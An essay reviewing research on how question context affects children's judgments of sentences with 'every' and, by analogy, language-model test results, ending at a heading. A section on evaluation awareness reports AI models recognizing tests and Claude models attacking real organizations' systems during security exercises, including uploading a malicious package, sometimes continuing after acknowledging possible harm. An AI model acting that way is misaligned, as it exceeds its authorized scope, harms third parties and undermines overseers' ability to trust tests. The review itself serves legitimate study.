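Stephen Crain and colleagues blamed the question, which is odd to ask when the donkey picture shows the farmers feeding donkeys and nobody has suggested that they might not be. The child looks for a reason for the question, notices the one donkey left over, and supposes that it must matter. As Gordon explains the argument, saying no is the only way she can show that she thinks the extra donkey matters.

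The condition of plausible dissent is meant to remove this oddity. Meroni and colleagues trace it to Bertrand Russell's 1948 remark that perception leads to a negative judgment only when the matching positive judgment "has already been made or considered". Someone who looks into a kitchen doesn't normally judge that there is no cheese on the table unless they had already considered whether there was some. Similarly, it makes sense to deny that every boy rode an elephant if all the boys considered riding an elephant but one chose a dinosaur instead.

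Russell's remark is about saying no, but the correct answer about the farmers is yes, so Crain and colleagues needed the condition to apply to both answers. If some of the boys considered a dinosaur before they all chose elephants, it makes sense to confirm that every boy rode an elephant, because they could easily have chosen differently. This extension is reasonable, but it goes further than Russell did.

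Crain had already used a similar idea successfully. In 1982 he and Henry Hamburger studied relative clauses. Children in earlier experiments had often made mistakes when they acted out sentences such as "The dog pushed the sheep that jumped over the fence." A speaker normally adds "that jumped over the fence" to pick out one sheep from several, but those experiments had given the children only one sheep. When Hamburger and Crain provided more sheep, children did much better.

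Crain and five colleagues published their experiments on "every" in 1996. In one story, a mother and her two children come into a ski lodge for a drink and find cups of hot apple cider and bottles of soda on a table. The mother takes cider. The children are tempted by the soda, but she persuades them that cider will warm them up, and each takes a cup. Some full cups are left over, just as one donkey was left over. Kermit then says, "Every skier drank a cup of hot apple cider."

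Children aged three to five correctly accepted sentences like this 88% of the time. According to Gordon, they included children who had objected to the spare donkey. This is hard to explain if those children had the wrong grammar for "every", because they would have used the same grammar in the ski lodge story. But the right answer was now "yes", so the 88% includes any children who would have agreed with Kermit whatever he said.

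### The plot or the cups?

Gordon accepted that the children understood "every" but wasn't convinced that plausible dissent was why they did better. The story differs from the picture in many ways. For example, the leftover cups play little part in the plot, while a spare donkey in a still picture is hard to miss. Gordon suggested pointing out the undrunk cups to the children to see if the errors came back, and making the spare donkey less noticeable to see if the errors went away. Until somebody had done this, he advised experimenters to both provide plausible dissent and keep spare objects in the background.

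Meroni and colleagues reply that the 1996 study had already drawn the children's attention to the spare objects at the end of each story. They also ran a new experiment that made the spare object hard to overlook. Three farmers enter a rodeo that has four horses and two dinosaurs. The experimenter points out that one horse has no saddle and is probably wild. Each farmer thinks about riding a dinosaur, which would win him the competition, and then about the wild horse, but decides that both are too dangerous and takes an ordinary horse. Kermit mentions the wild horse again and then says the test sentence, "Every farmer rode a horse."

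Sixteen children between three and six each judged three such sentences, and they correctly accepted them on 43 of 48 trials (90%). A prominent spare object is therefore not enough to cause the error. However, the story also explains why nobody is riding the wild horse, since three farmers have tried it and rejected it. Children may object to the donkey because they can't see why it is there, so a prominent spare object could still cause the error when the story gives no reason for it.

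It is also compatible with the theory of Kenneth Drozd and Erik van Loosbroek, who compared children's "every" with the adult "many". "Many Scandinavians have won the Nobel Prize in Literature" can seem true even though only a tiny share of Scandinavians have won it, because many of the *winners* are Scandinavian. Drozd and van Loosbroek proposed that children can reverse "every" in the same way. "Every boy is riding an elephant" would then have its adult meaning when the conversation is about the boys, but would mean that every elephant has a boy on it when the conversation is about the elephants. The rodeo story is about farmers who make decisions, so on this theory, too, children should understand the sentence as adults do.

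Meroni and colleagues tested the theory separately with pictures. One showed four tigers and three balloons, so one tiger had no balloon. The experimenter pointed to each balloon and remarked on the beautiful butterfly on it, to make balloons the topic. Kermit then said, "Every tiger is holding a balloon." If children can switch the sentence around, they should accept it, because every balloon is held by a tiger. Children aged three to five rejected it on 46 of 51 trials (90%).

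This result also helps with the problem of children who agree with everything. The rodeo group said yes to 90% of true sentences, and the tiger group said yes to 10% of false ones. Together, these rates would give a d' of about 2.5 and almost no bias. But the calculation is only a rough guide, because it combines two different groups, one watching a story and the other looking at pictures.

### Fewer errors without plausible dissent

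The strongest evidence against Crain's explanation comes from *Quantification without Qualification without Plausible Dissent* (Sugisaki and Isobe, 2001), which tested Japanese-speaking children using pictures with no story. In one version, three cats were each bouncing a ball and there was one spare ball. In the other, there were at least four spare balls. Rakhlin reports that 37.5% of answers were correct with one spare ball and 87.5% with four or more.

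The second figure is almost the same as the 88% from the ski lodge. Neither picture suggests that the cats might have done something else, so if the missing alternative caused the errors, the children should have done equally badly with both. Children can therefore give adult answers without plausible dissent, though plausible dissent may be enough to get them.

Rakhlin's own explanation is that children may take "a wagon" to mean a particular wagon. "Every boy is pulling a wagon" can mean that each boy is pulling some wagon, or that there is one wagon that all the boys are pulling. A single spare wagon stands out, so a child may think the sentence is about that one and say no because nobody is pulling it. When there are four spare wagons, none stands out and the error disappears. On this account, the child knows what "every" and "a" mean but has picked a reading that an adult would reject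 as unlikely.

Spare objects don't help every child, though. Minai and colleagues describe their earlier study of four- and five-year-olds, which also used pictures with several spare objects. The children fell into two groups, one right 90.6% of the time and the other 1.2%. Of the 21 children in the second group, 19 got all four items wrong. An average such as 37.5% can therefore come from a few children who are nearly always right and many who are nearly always wrong. The successful children were also better at a card game in which they had to switch from sorting by color to sorting by shape. The others may have been unable to take their attention off the spare objects once they had noticed them.

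Hungarian preschoolers also made fewer errors with a photograph of children in highchairs at a restaurant than with a line drawing of the same arrangement. An empty highchair is normal in a restaurant, but in a simple drawing somebody must have put it there on purpose.

The neatest change, in *Examining children's sensitivity to morphologically-marked focus in the comprehension of question sentences* (Özturhan and Minai, 2026), was to move one particle in the question. Turkish forms yes/no questions with the particle *mI*, which usually comes at the end. Moving it to the subject turns "Is every child holding a balloon?" into something like "Is it every child that is holding a balloon?" The pictures always contained a spare balloon. Preschoolers wrongly answered "no" significantly less often when the particle was on "every child". The move made it clearer that the question was about the children,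 without adding a story, hiding the balloon or suggesting another outcome.

This may be what the successful versions have in common. A story about skiers focuses on the skiers, while four spare balls look like background. In a 2022 experiment that Minai and colleagues describe, Dimitrios Skordos and colleagues kept plausible dissent but varied how clearly the children could tell which question the sentence was meant to answer, such as how many skiers drank cider. The children made fewer errors when the question was clear. If this explanation is right, Crain and colleagues were correct to blame the test rather than the children's grammar, but plausible dissent is only one way to fix the test.

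Criticism from other linguists peaked in 2004, in a published exchange about Crain and Thornton's book. Drozd reviewed the book, and Philip replied in *Clarity of purpose in L1 acquisition research* (2004), which agrees that the research programme has serious problems and uses the 1996 experiments as its main example. Comparing a story with a picture can't show whether plausible dissent made the difference in those experiments, because the story itself might have helped. A direct test would be to tell the ski-lodge story with and without the soda. If children did just as well when nobody was tempted by anything else, the improvement would have to come from the story rather than from plausible dissent.

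Meroni and colleagues had already told critics who found that plausible dissent made no difference that negative findings are generally not good grounds for a conclusion. That is fair, since a weak experiment can miss a real effect, but the point doesn't apply to Sugisaki and Isobe, whose finding is positive.

### The same children from four to seven

Most of these experiments tested no more than a few dozen children. In *Children's quantification with every over time*, Aravind, de Villiers and colleagues tested 140 children four times between the ages of four and seven. They used pictures and plain yes/no questions, without a story. For two questions, the picture showed a spare object, such as an extra baby for "Is every daddy holding a baby?", and the correct answer was yes. For the other two, it showed a spare person, such as a woman without a boat for "Is every woman sailing a boat?",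 and the correct answer was no.

The table shows how many children got both questions of each kind wrong. The values of d' and the criterion c come from the group's average scores, with the spare-object questions as true items and the spare-person questions as false ones.

| Average age | Both spare-object questions wrong | Both spare-person questions wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 8% | 65% | 0.26 | −0.79 |
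| 4.8 | 34% | 39% | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| 5.8 | 51% | 21% | 0.24 | +0.39 |
| 6.7 | 64% | 4% | 0.89 | +1.03 |

The famous error becomes more common with age. At four, hardly any of the children objected to the spare baby, but by nearly seven most of them did. Children with larger vocabularies and better syntax also made the error more often, which one would not expect if an immature grammar caused it. Plausible dissent doesn't explain the pattern well, because four-year-olds should need a sensible question at least as much as seven-year-olds.

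d' hardly changed over the first three rounds. The children went from saying yes to most questions to saying no to most of them, but their answers barely distinguished true from false. One possible reason is that the youngest children just liked saying yes. Aravind and colleagues checked this with questions containing "only", where the right answer was no. The 58 children who didn't always say yes to those showed the same but weaker trend with "every".

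Aravind and colleagues think that the youngest children don't know what "every" means, and take "every woman is sailing a boat" to mean that several women are. Such a child says yes to both kinds of picture, as a child with a yes bias does. In an earlier study, Emily Altreuter and Jill de Villiers used a task that can distinguish the two, asking 64 children between five and eight to make up true sentences beginning with "every". When shown pictures in which most but not all of the cats had an apple, children who had wrongly said yes in the first session said, "Every cat is holding an apple." A yes bias can't explain this, because nobody had asked them a yes/no question.

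Aravind and colleagues suggest that the older children expect the sentence to describe the whole picture. "Every daddy is holding a baby" leaves out the baby that is on its own, so it is a poor answer to "What is happening here?" Adults can work out that the question must be about the fathers, but they also make mistakes, even though they know what "every" means. Fifteen students who had to answer quickly were right about 76% of pictures with a spare object and 93% of those with a spare person, and were slower when the spare was an object. With so few students, the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but in an earlier study by Minai and colleagues, adults made errors 40% of the time.

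Minai and colleagues' 2023 study tracked the eye movements of participants aged 4 to 79 as they answered. Some of those under 18 objected to the spare object at first, then switched to adult answers partway through the test, as they began to look at it less. They are unlikely to have acquired a new grammar during the session.

Some evidence points the other way. Nicolae's *Lack of access to alternatives can feed distributive inferences* discusses a proposal that children who hear "Every child had a dessert" infer that somebody ate each dessert, and so say no if one is left. Inferences of this kind normally disappear when the sentence is negated. But a 2021 study found that the children who rejected the sentence because of a leftover dessert also accepted "Not every child had a dessert" for the same reason. This looks more like a difference in what they think the sentence means than an inference.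 Nicolae points out that the proposal can still hold if children add the inference before they apply "not", but that is an extra assumption.

These results also make the tiger experiment harder to interpret. The children in Meroni and colleagues' study, aged three to five, rejected the false sentence 90% of the time. Those in Aravind's study answered only a quarter of the comparable questions correctly at age 4.2 and about half at 4.8. Meroni's children attended a university preschool and judged a puppet, while most of Aravind's came from low-income families and answered a direct question. Either difference could matter. A researcher who had seen only one study would have reached a very different conclusion about what four-year-olds know than one who had seen only the other.

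### What a failure can still show

Each time children failed a test of "every", somebody found a version in which they succeeded. They may have known the word already. But if researchers treat every failure as a fault in the test and every success as proof of knowledge, no result could show that children don't know something. In *How not to undermine the goal of an acquisition theory*, Roeper (2004) valued Crain and Thornton's refinements but had a related concern that making their method the standard could do more harm than good to the understanding of how children learn language. Lust (2004), in *Facing Plato's cave*, credited Crain and Thornton with showing linguists that changing the method changes what children do, which psychologists already knew.

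Crain and Thornton answer that success is more informative than failure. A child can fail because she is bored or the question confuses her, but she can't easily keep succeeding without the knowledge being tested, as long as a child who lacked it would answer differently. Children who know a rule should do nearly as well as adults once the obstacles are gone, so a score of 60% in a well-designed task would count against the claim that they know it. When a child says that Kermit is wrong, the experimenter asks what really happened, to check that she is rejecting the sentence for the right reason.

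This works well for the jumping contest, where a child who doesn't know the rule has a good reason to say yes and the right answer is no. It works much less well for the ski lodge, where a child who thinks that "every" means "several" would accept Kermit's sentence about the cider, and so would a child who always says yes. Aravind's results suggest that both kinds of children are common at age four. The 88% would count as evidence of knowledge only if the same children also said that Kermit was wrong when they heard a story told in the same way in which one skier chooses soda.

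The high standard doesn't fully answer the objection either. A score of 60% counts against the theory only if the researchers accept that the task was well designed. If they instead look for another obstacle, they can keep doing so indefinitely. They could limit this by deciding in advance which changes they will make and what result would persuade them to stop.

Gordon advises experimenters to be clear about what a study is for. If the aim is to find the most that a child can do, the experimenter should provide plausible dissent and minimize distractions. If the aim is to compare how children and adults handle a distraction, including an extra donkey is legitimate. But an experimenter who distracts children can't conclude from their resulting errors that they lack a grammatical principle.

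A failure can be informative when children succeed at something closely matched on the same test. Lidz describes an experiment in which he and Tim Hunter taught five-year-olds an invented word, "gleeb". For some of the children, "Gleeb girls are on the beach" meant that not all the girls were on the beach. For others, it meant that not all the people on the beach were girls. The two meanings are mirror images, and neither is more complicated outside language. The children learned the first meaning but not the second, and no known language gives a word like "every" or "some" the second kind of meaning. An odd question or a distracting picture should have made both versions hard, so the failure is probably evidence about what children can learn.

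## Context and felicity in tests of language models

Children who know what "every" means can still answer wrongly when they can't see why anyone would ask the question. Most tests of language models consist of isolated questions that nobody in the prompt has a reason to ask. No study has shown directly that this makes models look more ignorant than they are, but several come close.

### Questions with a false assumption

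An adult who hears "How old is the current king of France?" will usually object that France has no king. The question presupposes that there is one, so any direct answer accepts something false. A model that replies with an age may lack the information that France is a republic, or it may have the information and accept the presupposition anyway.

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared 14 models in two roles. As speakers, the models had to produce a suitable reply, and as judges they had to assess one. For false presuppositions, the data covered only three models, all now old. The prompts were in German and dealt with politically sensitive subjects. Human annotators had recorded whether each speaker's reply accepted the false assumption, rejected it or was unclear, and the judges had to sort replies into the same three groups.

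| Model | Set of prompts | Rejected the assumption as speaker | Sorted replies correctly as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Scenarios | 2% | 33% |
| LLaMA-8B | Scenarios | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | Scenarios | 84% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B | Claims | 10% | 38% |
| LLaMA-8B | Claims | 21% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | Claims | 38% | 63% |

The two smaller models seem to recognize a bad reply more often than they avoid giving one. But a judge who picked one of the three labels at random would be right 33% of the time, and Mistral-7B scored no higher than that on the first set. The judges' prompt also stated the false assumption, and a judge can tell whether a reply goes along with an assumption without knowing that it is false. So the gap is weak evidence that the models knew the facts and failed to use them. An assumption may also be easier to reject once someone has stated it, as the condition of plausible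 dissent would predict. Researchers could check this by stating the assumption for the speakers too.

GPT-4o's performances as speaker and judge seem closely linked. On the first set, it had rejected the assumption in 97% of the cases it judged correctly and 3% of those it judged incorrectly. But a judge that labelled every reply a rejection would produce much the same pattern when assessing its own replies, because it would be right exactly when it had rejected the assumption as a speaker. A response bias could therefore explain some of the link.

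The second task tested the choice between words such as "a" and "the". "A sun rose over the hills" is odd because there is only one sun, and speakers normally use "the" when they can. Qwen-3-14B chose the right word 42% of the time but judged finished sentences correctly 98% of the time. As speakers, most models did badly when the right word was "the" and nearly perfectly when it was "a". This looks like another response bias, perhaps because "a" had already appeared in the story. Two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed the reverse gap. They always chose the right word but judged only 86% and 82% of the sentences correctly.

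In the third task, which tested logical deduction, GPT-5 was perfect in both roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge, but the researchers' program could read only 5% of its replies, so that score is almost no evidence of how well it reasons.

### Correcting a belief instead of reporting it

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts of the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The answer is yes whatever *p* is, because the speaker has just said so. Models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when *p* was true, but 54.4% when it was false. They often corrected the belief instead of confirming that the speaker held it.

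The journal version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), covers 24 models. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models may do better.

A model that was guessing should have scored well above 14.4%, so R1 seems to have consistently answered a different question, probably whether *p* is true. That reading is fairly sensible, since people don't normally state a belief and then ask whether they hold it. A listener looking for a better reason for the question will probably conclude that the speaker wants to know whether the belief is right. Children who object to the spare donkey may be doing something similar.

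The models did better, though, when the belief belonged to a third person. "Mary believes that *p*. Does Mary believe that *p*?" is just as redundant, so redundancy can't be the whole explanation. One difference is that Mary isn't there to be corrected, while the user is, and companies train assistants to correct users' mistakes. To separate the explanations, a researcher could give the speaker a reason to ask, such as wanting the model to copy their answers into a questionnaire about personal beliefs. If the errors disappeared, the models could already tell belief from fact and had misjudged what the speaker wanted.

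### Task demands

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) takes the idea of task demands directly from developmental psychology. A task demand is anything that makes a test harder without being part of the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, turning sums into word problems adds a task demand to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

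Hu and Frank tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each ability. For example, they either asked a model which of two sentences was more grammatical or simply compared the probabilities it gave the two sentences. For number puzzles, they either had the model write the answer or compared its probabilities for a few given answers. If a model is right at a rate *p*₁ with the less demanding method and *p*₂ with the more demanding one, the gap between them is

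gap = ln[*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₂/(1 − *p*₂)]

Rates of 80% and 60% differ by 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98 in log-odds. Rates of 95% and 88% differ by nearly the same amount, 2.94 − 1.99 = 0.95, although the gap in percentage points falls from 20 to 7. A large model that is close to 100% on both methods has little room for a gap in percentage points, so that gap would appear to shrink with model size whatever the cause.

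The gap was smaller in larger models for number puzzles and grammar, as was a similar gap for predicting the last word of a passage. For trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, the trend went the same way but wasn't statistically significant. Hu and Frank also tested one 7-billion-parameter model at ten points during its training. Its abilities showed up earlier with the less demanding methods, much as children show what they know at a younger age when the task is simple.

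Later results only partly fit this pattern. The probe's advantage over the margin in Villuri's logic task also shrank as models grew. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse at judging sentences than at completing them, so researchers can't assume that the same format is easier for every model. Because neither Hu and Frank nor Villuri varied the reason for asking, their results are stronger evidence for taking care with test formats than for adding a felicity control.

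Such a control can help only if models are sensitive to what is reasonable to say. Dupoux's table had a question mark for machines in that row. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2025) has since adapted a children's test of this sensitivity. In the original, one puppet asks a question, two others answer, and the child picks the silly answer. If the question is "How do you prefer your tea?", one puppet might say "With milk" and the other "In a cup". Askari and colleagues wrote 2,250 items like this and checked which answer each model gave a higher probability.

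Models trained on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, preferred the sensible answer 58% of the time when the silly one was uninformative and 74% when it was untrue. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on far more text scored 76% and 83%. The children, aged six or seven, scored 58% and 100%. Only eight children took part, with five items of each kind, so their 58% is 23 answers out of 40, which could easily be luck. Still, even a model that is tiny by current standards was sensitive to more than grammar and truth.

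### What earlier sentences do to a probe

A felicity control adds sentences before the test sentence, and these can change a model's internal states as well as its answers. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how much preceding sentences change the output of a truth probe. They named their task after the truth-value judgment task used with children, citing Gordon.

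Each item had a premise and a hypothesis. In one set, the premise described a picture that the model couldn't see. For example, the prompt might present "Four children are playing in some water" as a correct description of the picture, followed by the hypothesis "The children are wet." In the other set, the premises were scientific facts. For example, New York is in the northern hemisphere and has winter in December, which is evidence against the hypothesis that its shortest day is in June.

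The researchers recorded the probability a probe gave each hypothesis alone, and again after the premise. The difference is the premise effect:

PE = *p*(hypothesis after premise) − *p*(hypothesis alone)

They then replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or with random characters. Neither should affect whether the hypothesis is true. They divided the size of any resulting shift by the size of the premise effect, so a score of 0 means the irrelevant text had no effect, and a score of 1 means it moved the probe as far as the real premise did.

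One of the better probes for Llama-2-7B was trained on science questions without premises. On average, it gave hypotheses a probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting ones. A good reader would respond in the same way, but the probe also scored 0.90 for unrelated sentences and 1.04 for random characters. The problem isn't limited to probes, since the model's own probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect" had scores of 0.90 and 0.96.

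These scores make the probe look worse than it probably is. They ignore the direction of each shift, so irrelevant text that pushes half the hypotheses up and half down gets a high score even though the shifts cancel out. They are also averages of ratios. Suppose real premises move one hypothesis by 0.40 and another by 0.02, while random characters move each by 0.04. The ratios are 0.1 and 2, which average 1.05, although the real premises moved the probe about five times as far in total. Schouten and colleagues left out the most extreme ratios, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

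The same kind of probe did better when trained on items that included premises. It then scored hypotheses at 0.92 after supporting premises and 0.10 after contradicting ones, and its scores for irrelevant text fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. Researchers who put a story before the test sentences should therefore train the probe on sentences that follow stories.

Schouten and colleagues also labeled the premise *incorrect* in the prompt. For the science facts, this lowered the average for supported hypotheses from 0.92 to 0.60. The model had probably learned many of these facts in training, but the probe's output depended heavily on how the prompt described them. For the pictures, the average fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. Even when the prompt labeled "four children are playing in some water" a wrong description, the probe still gave a very high probability that the children were wet.

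The probe's high number could come from the same crude association between words that made Levinstein and Herrmann's probes fail on "not". But it could also reflect how people use denials. People seldom deny a description that nobody would have considered, so the denial suggests a picture close to the description, perhaps with three children in the water instead of four. If the model has learned this, the high number is less of a mistake than it seems.

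In a further experiment, the researchers moved the model's internal state for the premise along the probe's direction, from true towards false. Supported hypotheses became less probable, by up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted ones became more probable. The direction therefore plays some part in how the model draws conclusions.

### Turning and stretching

If context changes what the probe reads, it may also change where in the model's states the information is. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) looked for such a change in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they instructed the model once to support it and once to refute it. They subtracted the internal state before the false reply from the state before the true one, and called the result a truth vector. They computed this vector with and without a relevant text in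 the prompt, then measured the angle between the two vectors and the change in length.

In the early layers, the two vectors were almost at right angles. The angle between them became much smaller in the middle layers, then either stayed about the same or grew again, depending on the text. Texts that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector more than texts that agreed with it. In the last layer of the Llama model, a contradicting text turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did. An agreeing text turned it at most 2 degrees further than random text did, and in some comparisons up to 10 degrees less.

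If reading a text turns the vector that separates true from false in a model, an old probe can mislead a researcher. A probe that still points in the old direction picks up a difference of only *v* cos θ between true and false, where *v* is the length of the new vector and θ is the angle between the old and new directions. At 60 degrees, that is half the full difference. The probe's accuracy could therefore fall even if the model separates true from false as well as before.

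Adarsh and colleagues found that context usually increased the separation, most consistently in Llama. Relevant text differed from random text mainly in how much it lengthened the vector in the two smaller models, and more often in how much it changed the vector's direction in the two larger ones. Neither measure consistently predicted changes in the models' output probabilities.

These vectors also may not represent truth. If somebody reversed every truth label, each vector would point the opposite way both with and without the text, and all the angles and lengths would stay the same. The measurements would be the same if the vectors only represented the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it. The researchers could flip the models' outputs by pushing the internal states along these vectors, but that would work under either interpretation.

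### When a shift is correct

A probe whose output changes with context may still be working correctly. An experimenter who tells a child the mermaid story needs the child's answers to depend on it. Likewise, when a model is given only a description of a picture, its answers should depend on that description.

Probability theory determines how large the change should be. The odds of a hypothesis given a premise are its earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the premise is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a hypothesis starts at even odds and the premise is four times as likely when the hypothesis is true, its odds become 4 to 1. That is a probability of 80%, so a probe that stayed at 50% would be wrong.

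When the context contradicts something the model learned in training, the right response depends on how reliable the context is. A reader should hardly change their mind after reading in one blog post that the shortest day in New York is in June, but should accept it in a story set on another planet. A large turn in Adarsh's contradicting texts may therefore mean that the model takes the text seriously, that it registers a conflict, or that it confuses the text's claims with the truth, and the angle can't distinguish these.

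Even unrelated sentences can be informative. If the first three statements on a page are false, the fourth is more likely to be false too, whatever it is about. Random characters are the clearest example of text that should make no difference, although even they might be a sign that the document is corrupted.

A researcher has to decide in advance whether the probe should detect what is true in the world or what is true given the prompt. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was unaffected by the premises and still did better than chance, so choosing a different layer doesn't seem to separate the two. The test items have to separate them, by including some statements that are true in the world but false given the prompt, and others that are the reverse.

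### When the model suspects a test

A child may wonder why an adult is asking about something they can both see. For a model, the most likely explanation of an odd question is often that somebody is testing it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Nolan (2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized tests, and once told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

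Newer models do this too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines verbalized metagaming as written reasoning about how the model's work will be graded or rewarded, and lists evaluation awareness as one reason for caution about the model's good results on alignment tests. According to Forkast, a trade publication, the safety lab Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a finding from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that the newer model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

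The 41.1% is hard to interpret alone because it covers only tests. A researcher also needs to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If that rate were 5%, the model's d' for telling tests from real work would be about 1.4. If it were also 41.1%, d' would be 0, and the model would be equally suspicious of tests and real work. Researchers who count only the suspicions the model writes down will also miss cases where suspicion affects its answer without appearing in its reasoning.

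Models also make the opposite mistake of treating a real situation as a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic thought at first that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation.

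In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying that it had relied too much on what Claude *said* it believed. Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic edited the evidence the model saw and reran the model from points within the incident. When the edits made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

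Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic takes this as a sign of biased reasoning, but the comparison doesn't establish that, because the copies hadn't read the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement was a reason to expect a simulation, and a careful reader would have given it some weight. The editing experiment is better evidence, since the model's actions hardly changed even when its stated view of the risk did.

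A second model, which Anthropic uses only internally, spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided that it was a complete replica. When the model later realized its mistake, it stopped at once, but in most reruns it continued the attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It became much less likely to go ahead when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

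These incidents suggest that, in a test of knowledge, one sentence about the situation at the start of the prompt can affect how a model treats everything after it. Hiding the test may not be the best solution. Children know that the puppet show is a game, but their answers are still informative because correcting an inattentive puppet makes sense within the game. A model might not need to be fooled either, as long as it has no reason to answer differently in a test.

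### The missing experiment

The belief questions are the best evidence so far that odd questions can make models look ignorant, because the models often failed to give the correct answer even though it was in the prompt. The results on false presuppositions are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The probe results are a reason for caution, because the sentences a researcher adds to make a question sensible may themselves change the measurement.

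None of these studies asks about the same fact with and without plausible dissent while keeping everything else the same. This would be easy to do with a language model. The researcher would put one of three contexts before each test sentence:

| Condition | Context |
|---|---|
| Plausible dissent | Ana and Ben are arguing about the capital of Australia. Ana thinks it is Canberra, and Ben thinks it is Sydney. |
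| Same names, no dissent | Ana and Ben are reading about the capital of Australia. Ana has a friend in Canberra, and Ben has a friend in Sydney. |
| No context | None |

The model would then judge either "The capital of Australia is Canberra" or "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The argument gives a reason to say either yes or no, but it doesn't reveal which is right. The second context mentions the same cities without presenting either as a disputed answer, so comparing the two contexts separates the effect of dissent from the effect of extra text. Half the items should mention the false answer first. The facts should also be more obscure than this one, because a model that already gets everything right can't improve.

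If odd questions hide what a model knows, d' should be higher in the argument condition than in the friends condition. If only the criterion changes, the argument has helped no more than a better cut-off would. With 1,000 true and 1,000 false sentences in each condition, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% would be more than three times its standard error.

The researcher should also record the logit margin and the output of a probe trained on all three contexts. If the argument improves the model's answers but not the probe's output, the model probably already had the information and the bare question failed to elicit it. If the probe's output improves too, the argument has changed what the model works out. Counting how often the model mentions being tested would also be useful, because the argument may help only by making the prompt look less like an exam.

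A second version could use facts that exist only in a story, such as the ski lodge with and without the soda. Children could take this version too, which would supply the comparison that Crain and colleagues' experiments lacked. If plausible dissent helped the children but made no difference to the models, researchers could leave it out of prompts and avoid the side effects of the extra text.

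## From an answer to a claim about knowledge

A child says that the puppet is wrong, and a linguist concludes that the child lacks some piece of grammar. This conclusion depends on a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how the child's knowledge produces her answer. In the truth value judgment task, the usual assumption is that a child accepts a sentence if she takes it to be true in the story and rejects it if she takes it to be false. This seemingly obvious assumption can fail even with a simple story about two horses.

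### One horse out of two

Two horses try to jump over a fence. One succeeds and the other doesn't. The puppet says, "Every horse didn't jump over the fence."

English allows two readings of this sentence. The "none" reading, that no horse jumped, is false, and the "not all" reading, that at least one horse didn't jump, is true. Linguists call this a scope ambiguity, because the meaning depends on which of the words "every" and "not" applies to the other. Scontras and Pearl, in *When pragmatics matters more for truth-value judgments*, report that adults accept the sentence 90 to 100% of the time and five-year-olds only 10 to 20%.

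By the usual linking hypothesis, the children didn't get the "not all" reading, since they would have judged the sentence true if they had. Perhaps their grammar doesn't produce that reading yet, or it takes them too much effort. The "none" reading follows the order of the words. In a sentence-completion experiment by Conroy and colleagues, adults chose it about 50% of the time without time pressure and 80% when they had to hurry.

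But fairly small changes make children much more willing to accept the sentence. In *Why children aren't universally successful with quantification*, Musolino and Lidz (2006) had the horses succeed at something else first. The puppet then said, "Every horse jumped over the log, but every horse didn't jump over the fence." Acceptance rose from 15% to 60%. Viau and colleagues got about the same rate by putting the earlier success in the story and leaving the puppet's sentence unchanged. An earlier success helps meet the condition of plausible dissent.

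Gualmini changed the question under discussion, the question that people in a conversation are trying to answer. When the story made children wonder whether *all* the characters would succeed, the children accepted an ambiguous sentence 90% of the time if it fully answered this question and 50% of the time if it only partly answered it.

Viau and colleagues also tried priming, in which one sentence makes a similar one easier to understand. Children first judged sentences such as "Not every horse jumped over the fence," which has only the "not all" meaning, and accepted them 80% of the time. They then accepted the ambiguous sentence 80% of the time too. Viau and colleagues concluded that priming had made the "not all" reading easier for the children to reach. But Scontras and Pearl point out that the first sentences also suggest that the conversation is about whether every horse jumped, so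 they may have changed what question the children thought the ambiguous sentence was answering as well.

None of these changes is likely to have taught children a new piece of grammar in one session, so many of the children who said no must already have had the second reading. One precaution is to include an ending in which both horses jump, which makes the sentence false on either reading. If an earlier success also made children more likely to accept the sentence with that ending, it might only have made them more agreeable.

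### A child who decides whether to speak

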